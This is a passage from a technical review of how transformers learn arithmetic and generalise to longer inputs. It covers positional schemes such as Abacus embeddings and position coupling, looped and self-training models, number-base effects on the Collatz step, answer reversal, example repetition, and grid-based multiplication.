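Missing entries in the addition table do not explain the failures either. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained tiny one-layer transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which together use all 200 entries in the table. The sums were written in the form 49+07=056. Models with ordinary learned position embeddings got 92% of them right, but only 0.08% when each number had one more leading zero, as in 049+007=0056.

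Shintani then fixed the failures one at a time, but each fix revealed another failure. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the sums with extra zeros to 44%, but the models still solved almost no real three-digit sums. They had learned to treat the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry, which it always is when adding two-digit numbers. After training on extra examples aimed at this error, the models got the top two digits right in 69% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, but the last two digits were also right in only 5% of those cases.

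Examples that taught the last two digits and the correct top two raised exact-match accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries. When Shintani repeated this step with larger two-layer models, only the tens digit was wrong in more than 95% of the remaining errors that had correct top digits. A final set of examples targeting the tens digit raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66% to 82%. Models this small, trained at first on a single layout, probably fail more abruptly than larger ones trained on many lengths, but the experiment shows that a low score on longer sums can reflect several different errors, and that fixing the alignment may expose another.

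### Marking the digits that belong together

The most successful remedies for addition mark which digits have the same place value. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used index hints, which Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had introduced a few months earlier. A letter before each digit marks its place, so 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. The model can then find the tens digits just by looking after each "a". The letters come in order from a list of 102 symbols, starting at a random point, so training on short sums gives the model practice with the whole list.

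Their best models combined these hints with three other changes: writing the units digit first, randomising the positions, and using an encoding called FIRE. FIRE adjusts the attention score between two symbols according to their distance, measured on a logarithmic scale relative to the position of the later symbol. This relative distance stays between 0 and 1 however long the string is.

Hints double the length of the problem and its answer, and the model has to write them as well as the digits. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) put the same information into the positional encoding instead. Their Abacus embeddings number each digit by its place within its own number, so all the tens digits in a problem share one position vector. In training, the count starts at a random point, normally between 1 and 100. For the longest test,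 training used starting points up to 101, so 20-digit training numbers covered positions up to 120.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, developed nearly the same idea independently. They add leading zeros to make the numbers equally long and write the answer with its units digit first. For 653 + 49 = 702, with a random starting point of 6, the model receives these symbols and position numbers:

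| Part of the problem | Symbols | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First number and plus sign | 6 5 3 + | 6 7 8 9 |
| Second number | 0 4 9 | 6 7 8 |
| Equals sign and reversed answer | = 2 0 7 0 | 9 8 7 6 5 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 all have position 8, the tens digits 5, 4 and 0 all have position 7, and so on. All three remedies extended addition far beyond the training lengths:

| Remedy | Longest training sums | Longest successful sums | Runs behind the result |
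|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits, above 98% | Best of 10 |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 120 digits, at least 95% | All 5 |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits, above 95% | Median of 8 |

Success in the best of ten runs is a much weaker standard than success in all five runs. With index hints, all ten runs were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. McLeish and colleagues describe a range from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits. Both the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples affected accuracy on longer sums. Making the model ten times larger did not reliably improve it, and weight decay helped only slightly.

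In most of these runs, the errors on 100-digit sums look like slips rather than a wrong method. Excluding two runs that failed almost completely, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry. The compounding argument in *Faith and Fate* would predict this pattern for a model that has learned to add but does so imperfectly.

Carries can still be an obstacle in other models. In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that different attention heads in Mistral-7B, a pretrained language model, handled carries of different lengths. The model solved 2% of 20-digit sums. Intervening in its calculations raised this to 38%, so the model had part of the ability but wasn't using it. Fine-tuning added a new mechanism for the harder cases, but the model still had trouble with longer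 sums.

The length of the training sums mattered more than their number. With index hints, Zhou, Alon and colleagues used the most examples for the shortest sums:

| Training lengths | Training examples | Longest successful sums |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| Up to 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| Up to 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
| Up to 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

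The model trained on the fewest examples therefore generalized furthest. Cho and colleagues got a similar result when they tested index hints with their own code. Their model, trained on sums of up to 30 digits, did not succeed beyond 50 digits and failed completely from 70. With position coupling, training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums. A better way of marking the digits helped more than adding tens of millions of short sums to the training data.

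Cho and colleagues saved several versions of each position-coupling model during training and tested whichever had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. The model never trained on these sums, but using them to choose the version makes the results look better than they otherwise would.

Cho and colleagues also studied how a small one-layer model adds. Its two attention heads appear to attend to different columns. When the model writes the hundreds digit of 653 + 49, the first head attends to the 6 and the 0 in the hundreds column. The second attends to the tens column, including the answer digit 0 that the model has already written. The 5 and 4 add up to only 9, so an answer digit of 0 means that the column total was 10 and there is a carry. The same rule works in every column. Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of modular addition by editing the network. Cho and colleagues did not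 do this and inferred the rule from the attention weights, but the weights closely match those of a network that they built by hand and proved can add.

McLeish and colleagues tested alignment without addition by giving models two strings of zeros and ones, only one of which contained a 1. The model had to write a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in its original place. Models with Abacus embeddings again handled longer strings than models with other encodings, which supports the idea that alignment is the main obstacle. The models still did worse on this task than on addition, mostly because they wrote one zero too many or too few.

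Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE at sorting longer numbers but worse at sorting longer lists. McLeish and colleagues trained models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus scored 69% and FIRE 55%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers, Abacus scored 10% and FIRE 21%. Abacus embeddings number the digits within each number, which does not help a model keep track of how many numbers there are.

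Position coupling can also work on other tasks if someone works out which symbols to couple. Cho and colleagues applied it to a puzzle based on the game Minesweeper, in which the model counts the mines around each square, by giving every square a row number and a column number. After training on boards up to nine squares wide, the model stayed above 98% accuracy up to a width of 12 and was near 90% at 14. A model with no positional encoding failed even at the training sizes.

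### Repeating the same layers

Looped transformers address a different difficulty, the fixed number of layers. They apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so a longer problem can get more computation without more parameters. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) used as many passes as the problem had digits and added the original input again before each pass. Their models had no positional encoding and produced the whole answer after the last pass, instead of one symbol at a time.

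To compute parity, for example, the model could shift the string by one place on each pass and combine the next digit with the running result. The training examples give only the final answer, but that answer must be correct after six passes for a six-digit string and after seven for a seven-digit string. Because the model uses the same block for both lengths, training favours a step that it can repeat.

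Fan and colleagues trained a looped transformer on binary problems of fewer than 20 digits. Its accuracy on parity stayed nearly perfect beyond 40 digits, whereas the ordinary transformer in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments failed to learn parity even at length 20. On binary addition and copying, the looped model was almost perfect on problems ten digits longer than any in training. An ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the looped block failed at that length. The looped model did not need reversed answers or any marking of place value, but its training data had to include the number of steps each problem takes. At test time, the model could determine the number of passes by stopping where its confidence was highest.

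The average run does less well. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained each version of the design 32 times on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits, then tested it on sums of 20 to 60 digits. With Fan and colleagues' rule of n passes for n digits, some runs still worked on sums much longer than those in training, while others failed on sums only slightly longer. Kuo and colleagues attribute this instability to always matching the number of passes exactly to the length in training, which lets the model depend on stopping at one particular moment.

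They tried two ways of loosening this match. One was to pick the number of passes at random, within five of n. The other, learned stopping, added a small component that determines when to stop. Its reward is higher when the answer at that point has a lower loss.

| Passes in training for n digits | Right after some number of passes | Standard deviation between runs | Right when the model's own rule stops it |
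|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 7.4 points | 17.8% |
| n | 22.1% | 9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Within 5 of n | 30.9% | 5.9 points | 29.6% |
| Learned | 45.0% | 2.7 points | 39.2% |

Learned stopping made addition more accurate and more consistent between runs, but mean accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits. On copying, it was consistent but less accurate. It reached the right answer after some number of passes on 43% of the longer strings, compared with 69% for the plain rule of n passes. Less variation between runs therefore does not mean that the model has learned a step that works on longer problems.

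Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, examined what else a looped transformer needs. In their task, five owners each start with a ball of a different colour and swap balls in pairs, and the model has to predict who holds which ball at the end. The training problems had 2 to 10 swaps, with one pass through the loop per swap. The first three rows of the table compare single-layer looped models that differ only in how they receive the problem.

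| Model | Swaps written as | Positional encoding | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | One symbol each | None | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, one layer | One symbol each | Absolute | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Looped, one layer | Several words each | Absolute | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Looped, four wider layers | One symbol each | None | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | One symbol each | None | 38.1% | 0.0% |

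All five models are perfect or nearly perfect within the training range, so testing them only there would barely distinguish them. Looping lost most of its benefit when swaps were tied to absolute positions. The same happened when each swap was written in several words, which forces the model to find the swap before applying it. A larger looped block worked on longer problems, but even the strongest models were close to guessing at 40 to 80 swaps. These models could reuse what they had learned on some longer problems, but they had not learned a step they could repeat indefinitely.

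### Training on its own answers

The last remedy keeps the transformer's design unchanged and extends its range gradually. A model trained on sums of up to 16 digits may solve many 17-digit sums, even if it fails on 30-digit sums. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) started with such a model, a standard six-layer transformer with no positional encoding. They had it answer problems one digit longer than before, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process.

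The model was first trained on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. Each later round added 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, which the model answered itself and nobody checked. It became nearly perfect on sums of up to 100 digits. Going from 16 to 100 digits takes 84 rounds, or about 4.2 million added sums, which is about twice the number of correct sums it started with. With the same method, a model that started with copying strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of more than 120.

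On harder tasks, the model's mistakes entered its training data and produced more mistakes. When numbers were written with the leading digit first, accuracy on addition collapsed within a few rounds. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues noticed that wrong answers were often too short, so they discarded answers noticeably shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, a model that started with sums of up to 10 digits was more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

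Multiplication needed a stronger filter. The models wrote out the partial products, and their first training set had problems of up to five by five digits. Without filtering, accuracy on six-by-six problems was 13.7% after seven rounds and varied considerably between runs. The researchers made use of this variation by training five models and keeping an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-by-six problems, 31% of all the models' answers were right, compared with 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote. Combining the vote with the length filter gave near-perfect accuracy on problems up to nine by nine after 31 rounds, and a faster schedule reached ten by ten in 19 rounds.

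The experiment shows that the model can repeatedly extend its range by one digit, with few enough errors to learn from its own answers. Its success at 100 digits is not length generalisation in the strict sense, because the final model has trained on long problems. The researchers gave it correct answers only for short problems, but they still had to supply the longer questions in order of difficulty. Introducing six-by-six multiplication all at once gave poor results.

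### Was the procedure learnable all along?

Those who think transformers learn real procedures can point out that the fixes for addition never give the model long sums or the addition table. The model still learns from short examples how to add digits and carry. If changing the position numbers is enough to extend its ability from ten-digit sums to 70-digit ones, the earlier failure is weak evidence about whether it can learn arithmetic. Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that nothing in the transformer's design prevents length generalisation, and that earlier attempts lacked the right combination of format and encoding.

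The opposing argument is that the designer has solved the hard part, because choosing these position numbers requires already knowing column addition. Zhou, Alon and colleagues say that finding the right digits is the main difficulty and that adding them is comparatively easy. Cho and colleagues describe their method as a way to build in the known structure of a task. Fan and colleagues call both Abacus embeddings and position coupling tailor-made and say they lack potential generality.

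A transformer with Abacus embeddings can add numbers far longer than those it trained on, but it learned only the adding and carrying from examples. When a sum is written as a line of symbols, the digits also have to be lined up, and the embeddings help with that step by marking each digit's position in its number. This help is reasonable, since teachers give children similar help by showing them how to write numbers in columns. But the model's success does not show that a transformer would learn to line up the digits without it.

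Looping and self-training give the model less information about place value, so they are better evidence that it can work out how digits line up. Both still involve other help. For looping, Fan and colleagues supply the number of steps. For self-training, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues order the problems by difficulty and choose filters to suit the task.

A single method that worked across unrelated tasks would largely settle the dispute. Researchers would have to fix the encoding and the training method before choosing the tasks, which might include addition, sorting, parity and tracking swaps. They would train only on short problems, give no information about which symbols belong together, and report every run. If the models from most runs then solved much longer problems, the first side would be right that the procedures were learnable all along. If each new task needed its own position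 numbers, the second side would be right that the designer supplies the essential part of the solution.

No transformer has yet passed such a test. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) ran something close to this test in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, using 21 tasks that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. On one task, a randomised version of RoPE scored 91.5%, while ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores with distance, scored 61.1%. On another, randomised RoPE scored 70.7% and ALiBi scored 100%. On modular arithmetic, using no positional encoding worked better than either. On parity, both RoPE and ALiBi scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

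Pert and colleagues designed a different kind of network, which did far better. It merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs until one vector is left. It scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks and at least 96% on the other three. The tasks can therefore be learned from short strings, at least by a network whose structure suits them. But on nested list calculations, which need more than a fixed number of states, every model tested, including this one, became less accurate as the inputs grew longer.

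For transformers, self-training comes closest to a general method. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the same basic approach to extend addition, copying, multiplication and maze solving to longer problems, although they adjusted the filters and the schedule for each task. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) also aims for generality. It has the model write out each state of a simulated computer in turn, so that a single format could serve almost any algorithm.

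## How far number format and choice of examples change the data needed

Abacus embeddings and position coupling extended addition to longer numbers by changing how digits are represented in the network's input. Changing the representation can also reduce the number of examples a transformer needs. If a network learns a calculation from 400 numbers in one notation but needs 6,000 in another, at least part of the data requirement comes from the notation. It is harder to say whether the transformer itself learns inefficiently, because someone had to find the better notation.

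### One calculation in six number bases

Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, measured how the choice of number base affects the data a transformer needs to learn a single Collatz step. The step maps an even number n to n/2 and an odd n to 3n + 1, whereas Charton and Narayanan's version also halves the odd case immediately. Each model had 11 million parameters, took the digits of n in a chosen base as input, and output the digits of the result, leading digit first. It trained for 30,000 training steps on a fixed set of 250 to 64,000 integers, drawn from integers up to 200,000. The data threshold is the number of training integers needed for 90% exact-match accuracy on unseen integers, estimated from the set sizes tested.

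| Base | Digits in 200,000 | Carry measure | Data threshold, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 4 | 0 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5 | 1/16 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 6 | 1/8 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 18 | 1/2 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

With 64,000 integers, accuracy was at least 99.9% in every base, so the base affected how much data the model needed but not the accuracy it could reach. In bases 6 and 8, every model fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Grokking, a long delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, appeared only when the set was too small. This is consistent with the idea of a critical dataset size from Varma and colleagues.

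The carry measure in the table explains most of the order. To compute 3n + 1 by hand, start at the right with a carry of 1. Triple each digit, add the incoming carry, write down the last digit of the total and pass the rest to the left. The carry is always 0, 1 or 2. Here is one digit in each of two bases, with totals in ordinary decimal notation:

| Base and digit | Carry in 0 | Carry in 1 | Carry in 2 |
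|---|---|---|---|
| Base 6, digit 4 | 12, pass on 2 | 13, pass on 2 | 14, pass on 2 |
| Base 8, digit 5 | 15, pass on 1 | 16, pass on 2 | 17, pass on 2 |

When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry into a digit never affects the carry out of it. A tripled digit is a multiple of 3, so adding a carry of at most 2 cannot reach the next multiple of 3, and therefore cannot reach the next multiple of 6. In base 8, the incoming carry can matter. Tripling the digit 5 gives 15, and an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, which raises the outgoing carry from 1 to 2. A row of digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one can pass a change along the whole number.

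A base-6 model can work out each digit of 3n + 1 from two neighbouring digits of n, while a base-8 model sometimes needs all the digits of n. For example, 169 and 173 differ only in their last digit in both bases. In base 6 they are 441 and 445, and 3n + 1 gives 2204 and 2224, which differ in one digit. In base 8 they are 251 and 255, and 3n + 1 gives 774 and 1010, which differ in every digit.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez turned this difference into a number that anyone can calculate before training. Let P_c be the probabilities of the outgoing carries when a random digit receives carry c. The carry measure is the largest distance between two of these distributions:

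η₁ = max over c and c′ of ½ Σ_k |P_c(k) − P_c′(k)|

In base 8, if the incoming carry is 0, a random digit produces an outgoing carry of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. If the incoming carry is 2, the probabilities are 2/8, 3/8 and 3/8. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities is 1/8. In bases divisible by 3, this measure is zero because the distributions are identical.

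The number of integers needed in each base was more closely related to carries than to input length. Shorter inputs might also be easier to learn from, and among bases 2, 8, 16 and 24 both explanations predict the same order, so Gomezjurado Gonzalez added bases 6 and 12 and wrote down three comparisons before training. The results of all three supported the carry explanation, by margins far larger than the differences between repeated runs. Base 6 needed about a fifteenth as many integers as base 8 despite its longer inputs. Across the six bases, the rank correlation with the number of integers needed was 0.94 for the carry measure and 0.32 for input length.

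The errors also suggest that carries made the task harder. Just below their thresholds, the models in bases 2, 8 and 16 were nearly perfect on even numbers, which need no tripling, but much less accurate on odd ones. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of digits sensitive to the incoming carry grew.

Two more tasks tested whether multiples of 3 are easier bases in general. One replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, for which the carry measure is zero in bases divisible by 5. The other divided n by 3 and dropped the remainder. In long division in base b, a remainder r followed by the digit d leaves a new remainder of (br + d) mod 3. In base 6, 6r is always a multiple of 3, so the new remainder depends only on d. The table shows average thresholds over two runs.

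| Task | Base 6 | Base 8 | Base 10 | Base 12 | Base 16 | Base 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n + 1 | 410 | 6,200 | not tested | 1,700 | 5,500 | not tested |
| 5n + 1 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 470 | 7,900 | 7,600 | 2,000 |
| Division by 3 | 430 | 2,800 | 3,300 | 500 | 3,400 | 3,600 |

Changing the multiplier from 3 to 5 raised the base-6 threshold from about 400 to 10,000, so base 6 has an advantage because it suits one particular calculation. Other networks also needed less data in base 6. A decoder-only transformer, the design most language models use, needed about 840 integers in base 6 and 7,200 in base 8. Quadrupling the main model's size lowered the thresholds to about 370 in base 6 and 4,000 in base 8.

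The size of the procedure cannot explain why the transformer needs more data in base 8 than in base 6. The procedure's table has one entry for each combination of a digit and an incoming carry, which makes 18 entries in base 6 and 24 in base 8. In either base, an ideal learner would see nearly all of them in a few dozen random integers. The transformer apparently needs most of the extra data to learn how far a carry can travel.

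The carry measure leaves some differences unexplained. It is zero for bases 6, 12 and 24, yet base 24 needs five times as many integers as base 6. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had not predicted that bases with more digit symbols would need more data, but noticed the pattern afterwards. It makes sense because a small training set has to cover more combinations when there are more symbols.

The thresholds also depend on the limit of 30,000 training steps. One base-8 model, trained on only 1,000 integers from a smaller range, generalised at around step 44,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez later froze the part of this model that reads the input and trained a new output part on 1,000 integers. Accuracy reached 96%, compared with 37% for a model trained from scratch on the same number. Much of the data is therefore needed for learning to read the digits in a useful way, and longer training can partly make up for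 having less data.

### Writing the units first

The best-known change of format comes from earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues in 2023. Their main model had 10.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing formats. They trained it on sums of numbers with up to three digits, written in four ways. The table illustrates each with 128 + 367 = 495.

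| Answer format | Training examples | Accuracy | Average symbols per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 495 | 10,000 | just over 85% | 13 |
| Reversed, 594 | about 2,500 | almost 100% | 15 |
| Digit and carry for each column, then the answer | 2,000 | 100% | 64 |
| Each step written out in full, then the answer | 1,000 | 100% | 281 |

Reversing the answer lets the model write each digit from one column and a carry, without adding intermediate results. The step-by-step formats needed fewer but longer examples, and the reversed format needed the fewest symbols overall. A thousand fully written-out sums contain about 281,000 symbols, while 2,500 reversed sums contain about 37,500.

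With reversed answers, the model went from failing to near-perfect accuracy as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues compare this jump to filling in an addition table from some known entries. Each entry is its row's value plus its column's value, so a known entry links one row to one column. Once enough entries connect all the rows and columns, the remaining entries can be calculated. For two-digit addition, the transformer and a standard algorithm for completing such tables both began to succeed at about 1,500 of the 10,000 entries.

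The transformer had learned more than this algorithm, which cannot handle a number missing from its examples. When Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers from training, the reversed-format model still added the missing numbers almost perfectly. But after training without any 5 in the units place, it solved only 66% of sums with a 5 there, although it had seen 5s in the tens and hundreds. A learner that used the same addition table for every column would have applied what it learned about 5s in those columns to the units.

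The choice of sums mattered too. Random numbers below 1,000 almost always have three digits, and random sums more often have one or two carries than none or three. Models trained on random sums were poor even at two-digit addition. Lee and colleagues included all 100 one-digit sums, more two-digit sums, and about equal numbers with zero, one, two and three carries, which improved accuracy on every kind of sum they tested.

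Reversing the answers helped more as the numbers got longer. As sums went from five to seven to ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the reversed format needed roughly the same number.

Digit order also affects multiplication. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) reports that a small GPT-2 model trained on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits was nearly perfect when it wrote the units first and much worse when it wrote the leading digit first. Dziri and colleagues' larger GPT-2 model failed on three-digit products after training on 90 million examples. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough that the 90 million figure is not a safe measure of how hard multiplication is for transformers. Writing the units first can also slow learning, as it did for small transformers trained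 to add four numbers at once.

### Repeating a small set

Repeating examples can also reduce how many distinct ones a model needs. Charton and Kempe held the total number of training examples fixed and varied how many were distinct. In one task, models found greatest common divisors (GCDs) and were scored by how many of the first 100 GCDs they got right. In the other, models multiplied two numbers of up to a million and gave the remainder after division by 67.

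| Distinct examples | GCDs right, about 1 billion examples in all | Remainders right, 600 million in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 | 1.6% |
| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| New examples throughout | 27 | 3.0% |

The best GCD models saw each example about 42 times. Models trained on smaller sets improved faster at first but then overfitted, getting better on their training examples and worse on others. On the remainder task, accuracy rose in sudden steps, and the last two levels were 51% and 99%. With 50 million distinct examples, 22 of 25 models got at least half the answers right, and seven of those reached 99%. Models that saw only new examples always answered 0 and had not learned the task even after two billion examples.

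Repeating examples also helped small networks with larger problems. Four-layer transformers trained on 500 million examples without repetition learned nothing about the eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices, but 4 of 30 models trained repeatedly on smaller sets reached 99% accuracy, at a tolerance of 5%.

Mixing repeated and new examples worked even better for GCDs. Charton and Kempe chose 50,000 random examples, drew a quarter of the training data from them and used new examples for the rest. Each chosen example appeared about 3,000 times in training, and the models got 67 GCDs right, compared with 25 when every example was new. The models did not learn when repeated and new examples were in separate batches. Choosing the repeated examples for their small numbers or large GCDs improved the results slightly at best. Changing the whole training distribution, as Charton had done earlier, helped far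 more.

Surprisingly, repeating the same random examples can help more than showing new ones, which contain at least as much information. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trace much of the benefit to how the layers of a network grow during training. A small random sample contains accidental imbalances, which enlarge the output layer's parameters early on. This speeds up learning in the input layer, where the network has to find out which parts of the input matter. Larger samples are more balanced, so this effect is weaker.

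One experiment used a form of parity in which only six of 20 digits count and the network has to discover which. A simple network without attention learned the rule in 1,500 steps when each step used the same 16,384 strings, but needed more than 2,000 when each step used all of the roughly one million possible strings. Training on the smaller set therefore took about a hundredth of the computation.

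The benefit remained when Liu and colleagues used random answers in the first phase of training, which can't teach the network anything about parity. Starting with random answers also helped a transformer learn modular addition. Adjusting the starting size of the parameters, or the learning rates of individual layers, narrowed the gap between small and large training sets and sometimes closed it. Liu and colleagues did not retest Charton and Kempe's models, but their explanation suggests that some failures on hundreds of millions of new examples were caused by poorly tuned training rather than too little data.

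Repetition also helped a larger language model, with 7 billion parameters. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the model improved more reliably with extra passes over the same worked solutions than with additional solutions, even when the solutions were wrong.

But repetition can do harm. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition damaged models trained on ordinary text when repeated documents made up a tenth of that text. The damage depended on both how many documents were repeated and how many times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model that trained nearly eight times on 579 successful solutions to an arithmetic puzzle lost almost all its accuracy within 20 updates of unrelated training. A model trained on thousands of solutions, each seen about once, kept its accuracy.

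### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changed the format much more radically, by writing the problem on a grid where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Multiplication seems to require combining distant digits, because every digit of a product can depend on many digits of both factors. Wei argues that this apparent requirement comes from writing the problem in a line and using a network that has to solve it in a fixed number of steps.

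The cell in row i and column j of the grid holds the product of bit i of one number and bit j of the other. For 3 times 3, or 11 times 11 in binary, the grid starts with four ones. Values then move diagonally into the first column, where those with the same place value add up. The ones, twos and fours places receive 1, 2 and 1. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 into the fours place, which then holds 2. That 2 also becomes 0 and carries 1 into the eights place, giving 1001, or 9.

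Wei trained a network with 321 parameters on numbers of two to six bits, and it learned the rules for moving and carrying. The network updates each cell from the cell itself and its eight neighbours, using the same parameters for every cell, and repeats the update until no cell changes. It multiplied every sampled pair correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits, or 683 times the longest training length. All ten training runs with a network of this size succeeded.

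This network is a neural cellular automaton, which differs from a standard transformer in having no attention and no fixed limit on the number of steps. It also had much less to learn than a model trained on problems and answers. The starting grid already contains all the products of single bits, lined up by place value along its diagonals. Training supplied the correct state of the grid after each step of a calculation. An extra input indicated whether each cell's value was odd or even, which determines the binary digit to write. Rounding after every step removed small errors before they could build up.

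The network used examples to learn a local rule for moving values and carrying. It learned this rule exactly, which shows that gradient descent can find a rule that works on inputs far longer than those in training, when the rule is local and the network can repeat it. But the experiment provides little evidence about how much data a network needs to discover multiplication.

Small transformers trained on the same grids learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed completely when they had to repeat that step on longer numbers. Wei attributes this failure to attention weights spreading over more cells as the grid grows. These transformers had only two layers and 6,625 parameters, so larger ones might do better. The comparison suggests that a format has to suit the network as well as the calculation.

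### Telling attention where to look

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, kept the transformer and the ordinary notation but gave the network hints about which symbols to combine. Before attention scores become weights, their logical mask adds a number to each score, close to zero for pairs of symbols the calculation needs to combine and strongly negative for other pairs. For addition, the mask favours digits in matching columns. Training can still adjust the mask.

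Ma and colleagues trained on a small share of the million possible pairs of three-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and tested on the rest. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Task | Training pairs | Ordinary transformer | With logical mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,000 | 1.0% | 60.4% |
| Multiplication | 30,000 | 6.5% | 77.5% |

The scores are exact-match accuracy. The addition results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The model also had to produce all the digits at once, so it couldn't use one digit to find the next. Lee and colleagues got nearly perfect addition without a mask, from about as many examples, when the model wrote the answer in reverse, one digit at a time.

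Building the same attention pattern into the initial query and key calculations helped much less, with scores of at most 2% on addition and 10% on multiplication. In related tests on simpler tasks, such patterns faded during training, while the mask changed little.

One of those simpler tasks shows why more data of the same kind would not always help. Each digit is 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two, x·y. The training set leaves out every case in which both are −1. All the remaining examples also fit a simpler rule, x + y − 1. When both digits are −1, the product is 1, but the simpler rule gives −3. The ordinary transformer got none of the missing cases right in any of five runs, and the masked one got all of them right.

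A random mask with the same number of adjustable values did not help on this task, so the gain came from the information in the mask. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that knowing in advance which symbols should interact is effectively an "oracle assumption".

### Is the cost in the format or in finding it?

On one reading, these results show that the data requirement is largely an artefact of number format. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used the same network, training method and range of integers in every base, yet the data needed varied by a factor of more than 15. A threshold measured in one notation therefore depends on that notation as well as on the transformer. Someone who tested only base 8 would conclude that the model needs thousands of integers to learn a rule that it can learn from about 400 in another base.

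The opposing reading is that needing a hand-picked format is itself a limitation. Writing n in base 6 adds no information about n, but it makes the calculation easier by keeping the carries short. Transformers cannot easily make that conversion themselves, since only eight of Charton and Narayanan's 108 models learned to convert between bases. The right base also depends on the procedure. Base 6 suits 3n + 1 but is among the worst bases for 5n + 1, and choosing base 10 instead requires examining the carries. In most real problems, numbers are given in base 10 with the leading digit first, whatever the calculation.

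Repetition fits the first reading best. The repeated examples can be a random subset, so the designer needs to know nothing about the task. Repeating them also removes the need for extra data, so the model cannot have needed that data for the information in it. The grid and the masks fit the second reading better, because the designer has to work out the structure of the calculation before training starts.

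A transformer can need much more data than another type of network even with a well-chosen format. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' running-total tasks, the transformer needed about 20 times as many lists as the LSTM when each network had its best format.

A method that found good formats automatically would strengthen the first reading, as long as the search didn't need as much data as it saved. *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* partly does this, with a two-stage search for the order in which a model should write its answer. The carry measure takes less computation, just a short calculation before training, but it requires knowing the rule for carrying. It therefore can't help with problems such as finding Lyapunov functions, which have no known general procedure.

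## How far showing the intermediate steps changes what is learned

Worked steps add results that a final-answer example leaves out, whereas a better number format rearranges the problem. These steps can help a transformer in two ways. During training, the model must predict each step's result, so the loss also depends on the intermediate calculations. When the model later solves a problem, it can read back the results it has written, so its layers only have to handle one short calculation at a time. Experiments on multiplication separate the two effects by training a model with steps and then having it answer without them.

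### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of two four-digit factors from the right, starting at 0, so that a_0 and b_0 are the units digits. Long multiplication then works out column k of the answer as follows:

s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k

t_k = s_k + r_{k−1}

c_k = t_k mod 10

r_k = t_k / 10, rounded down

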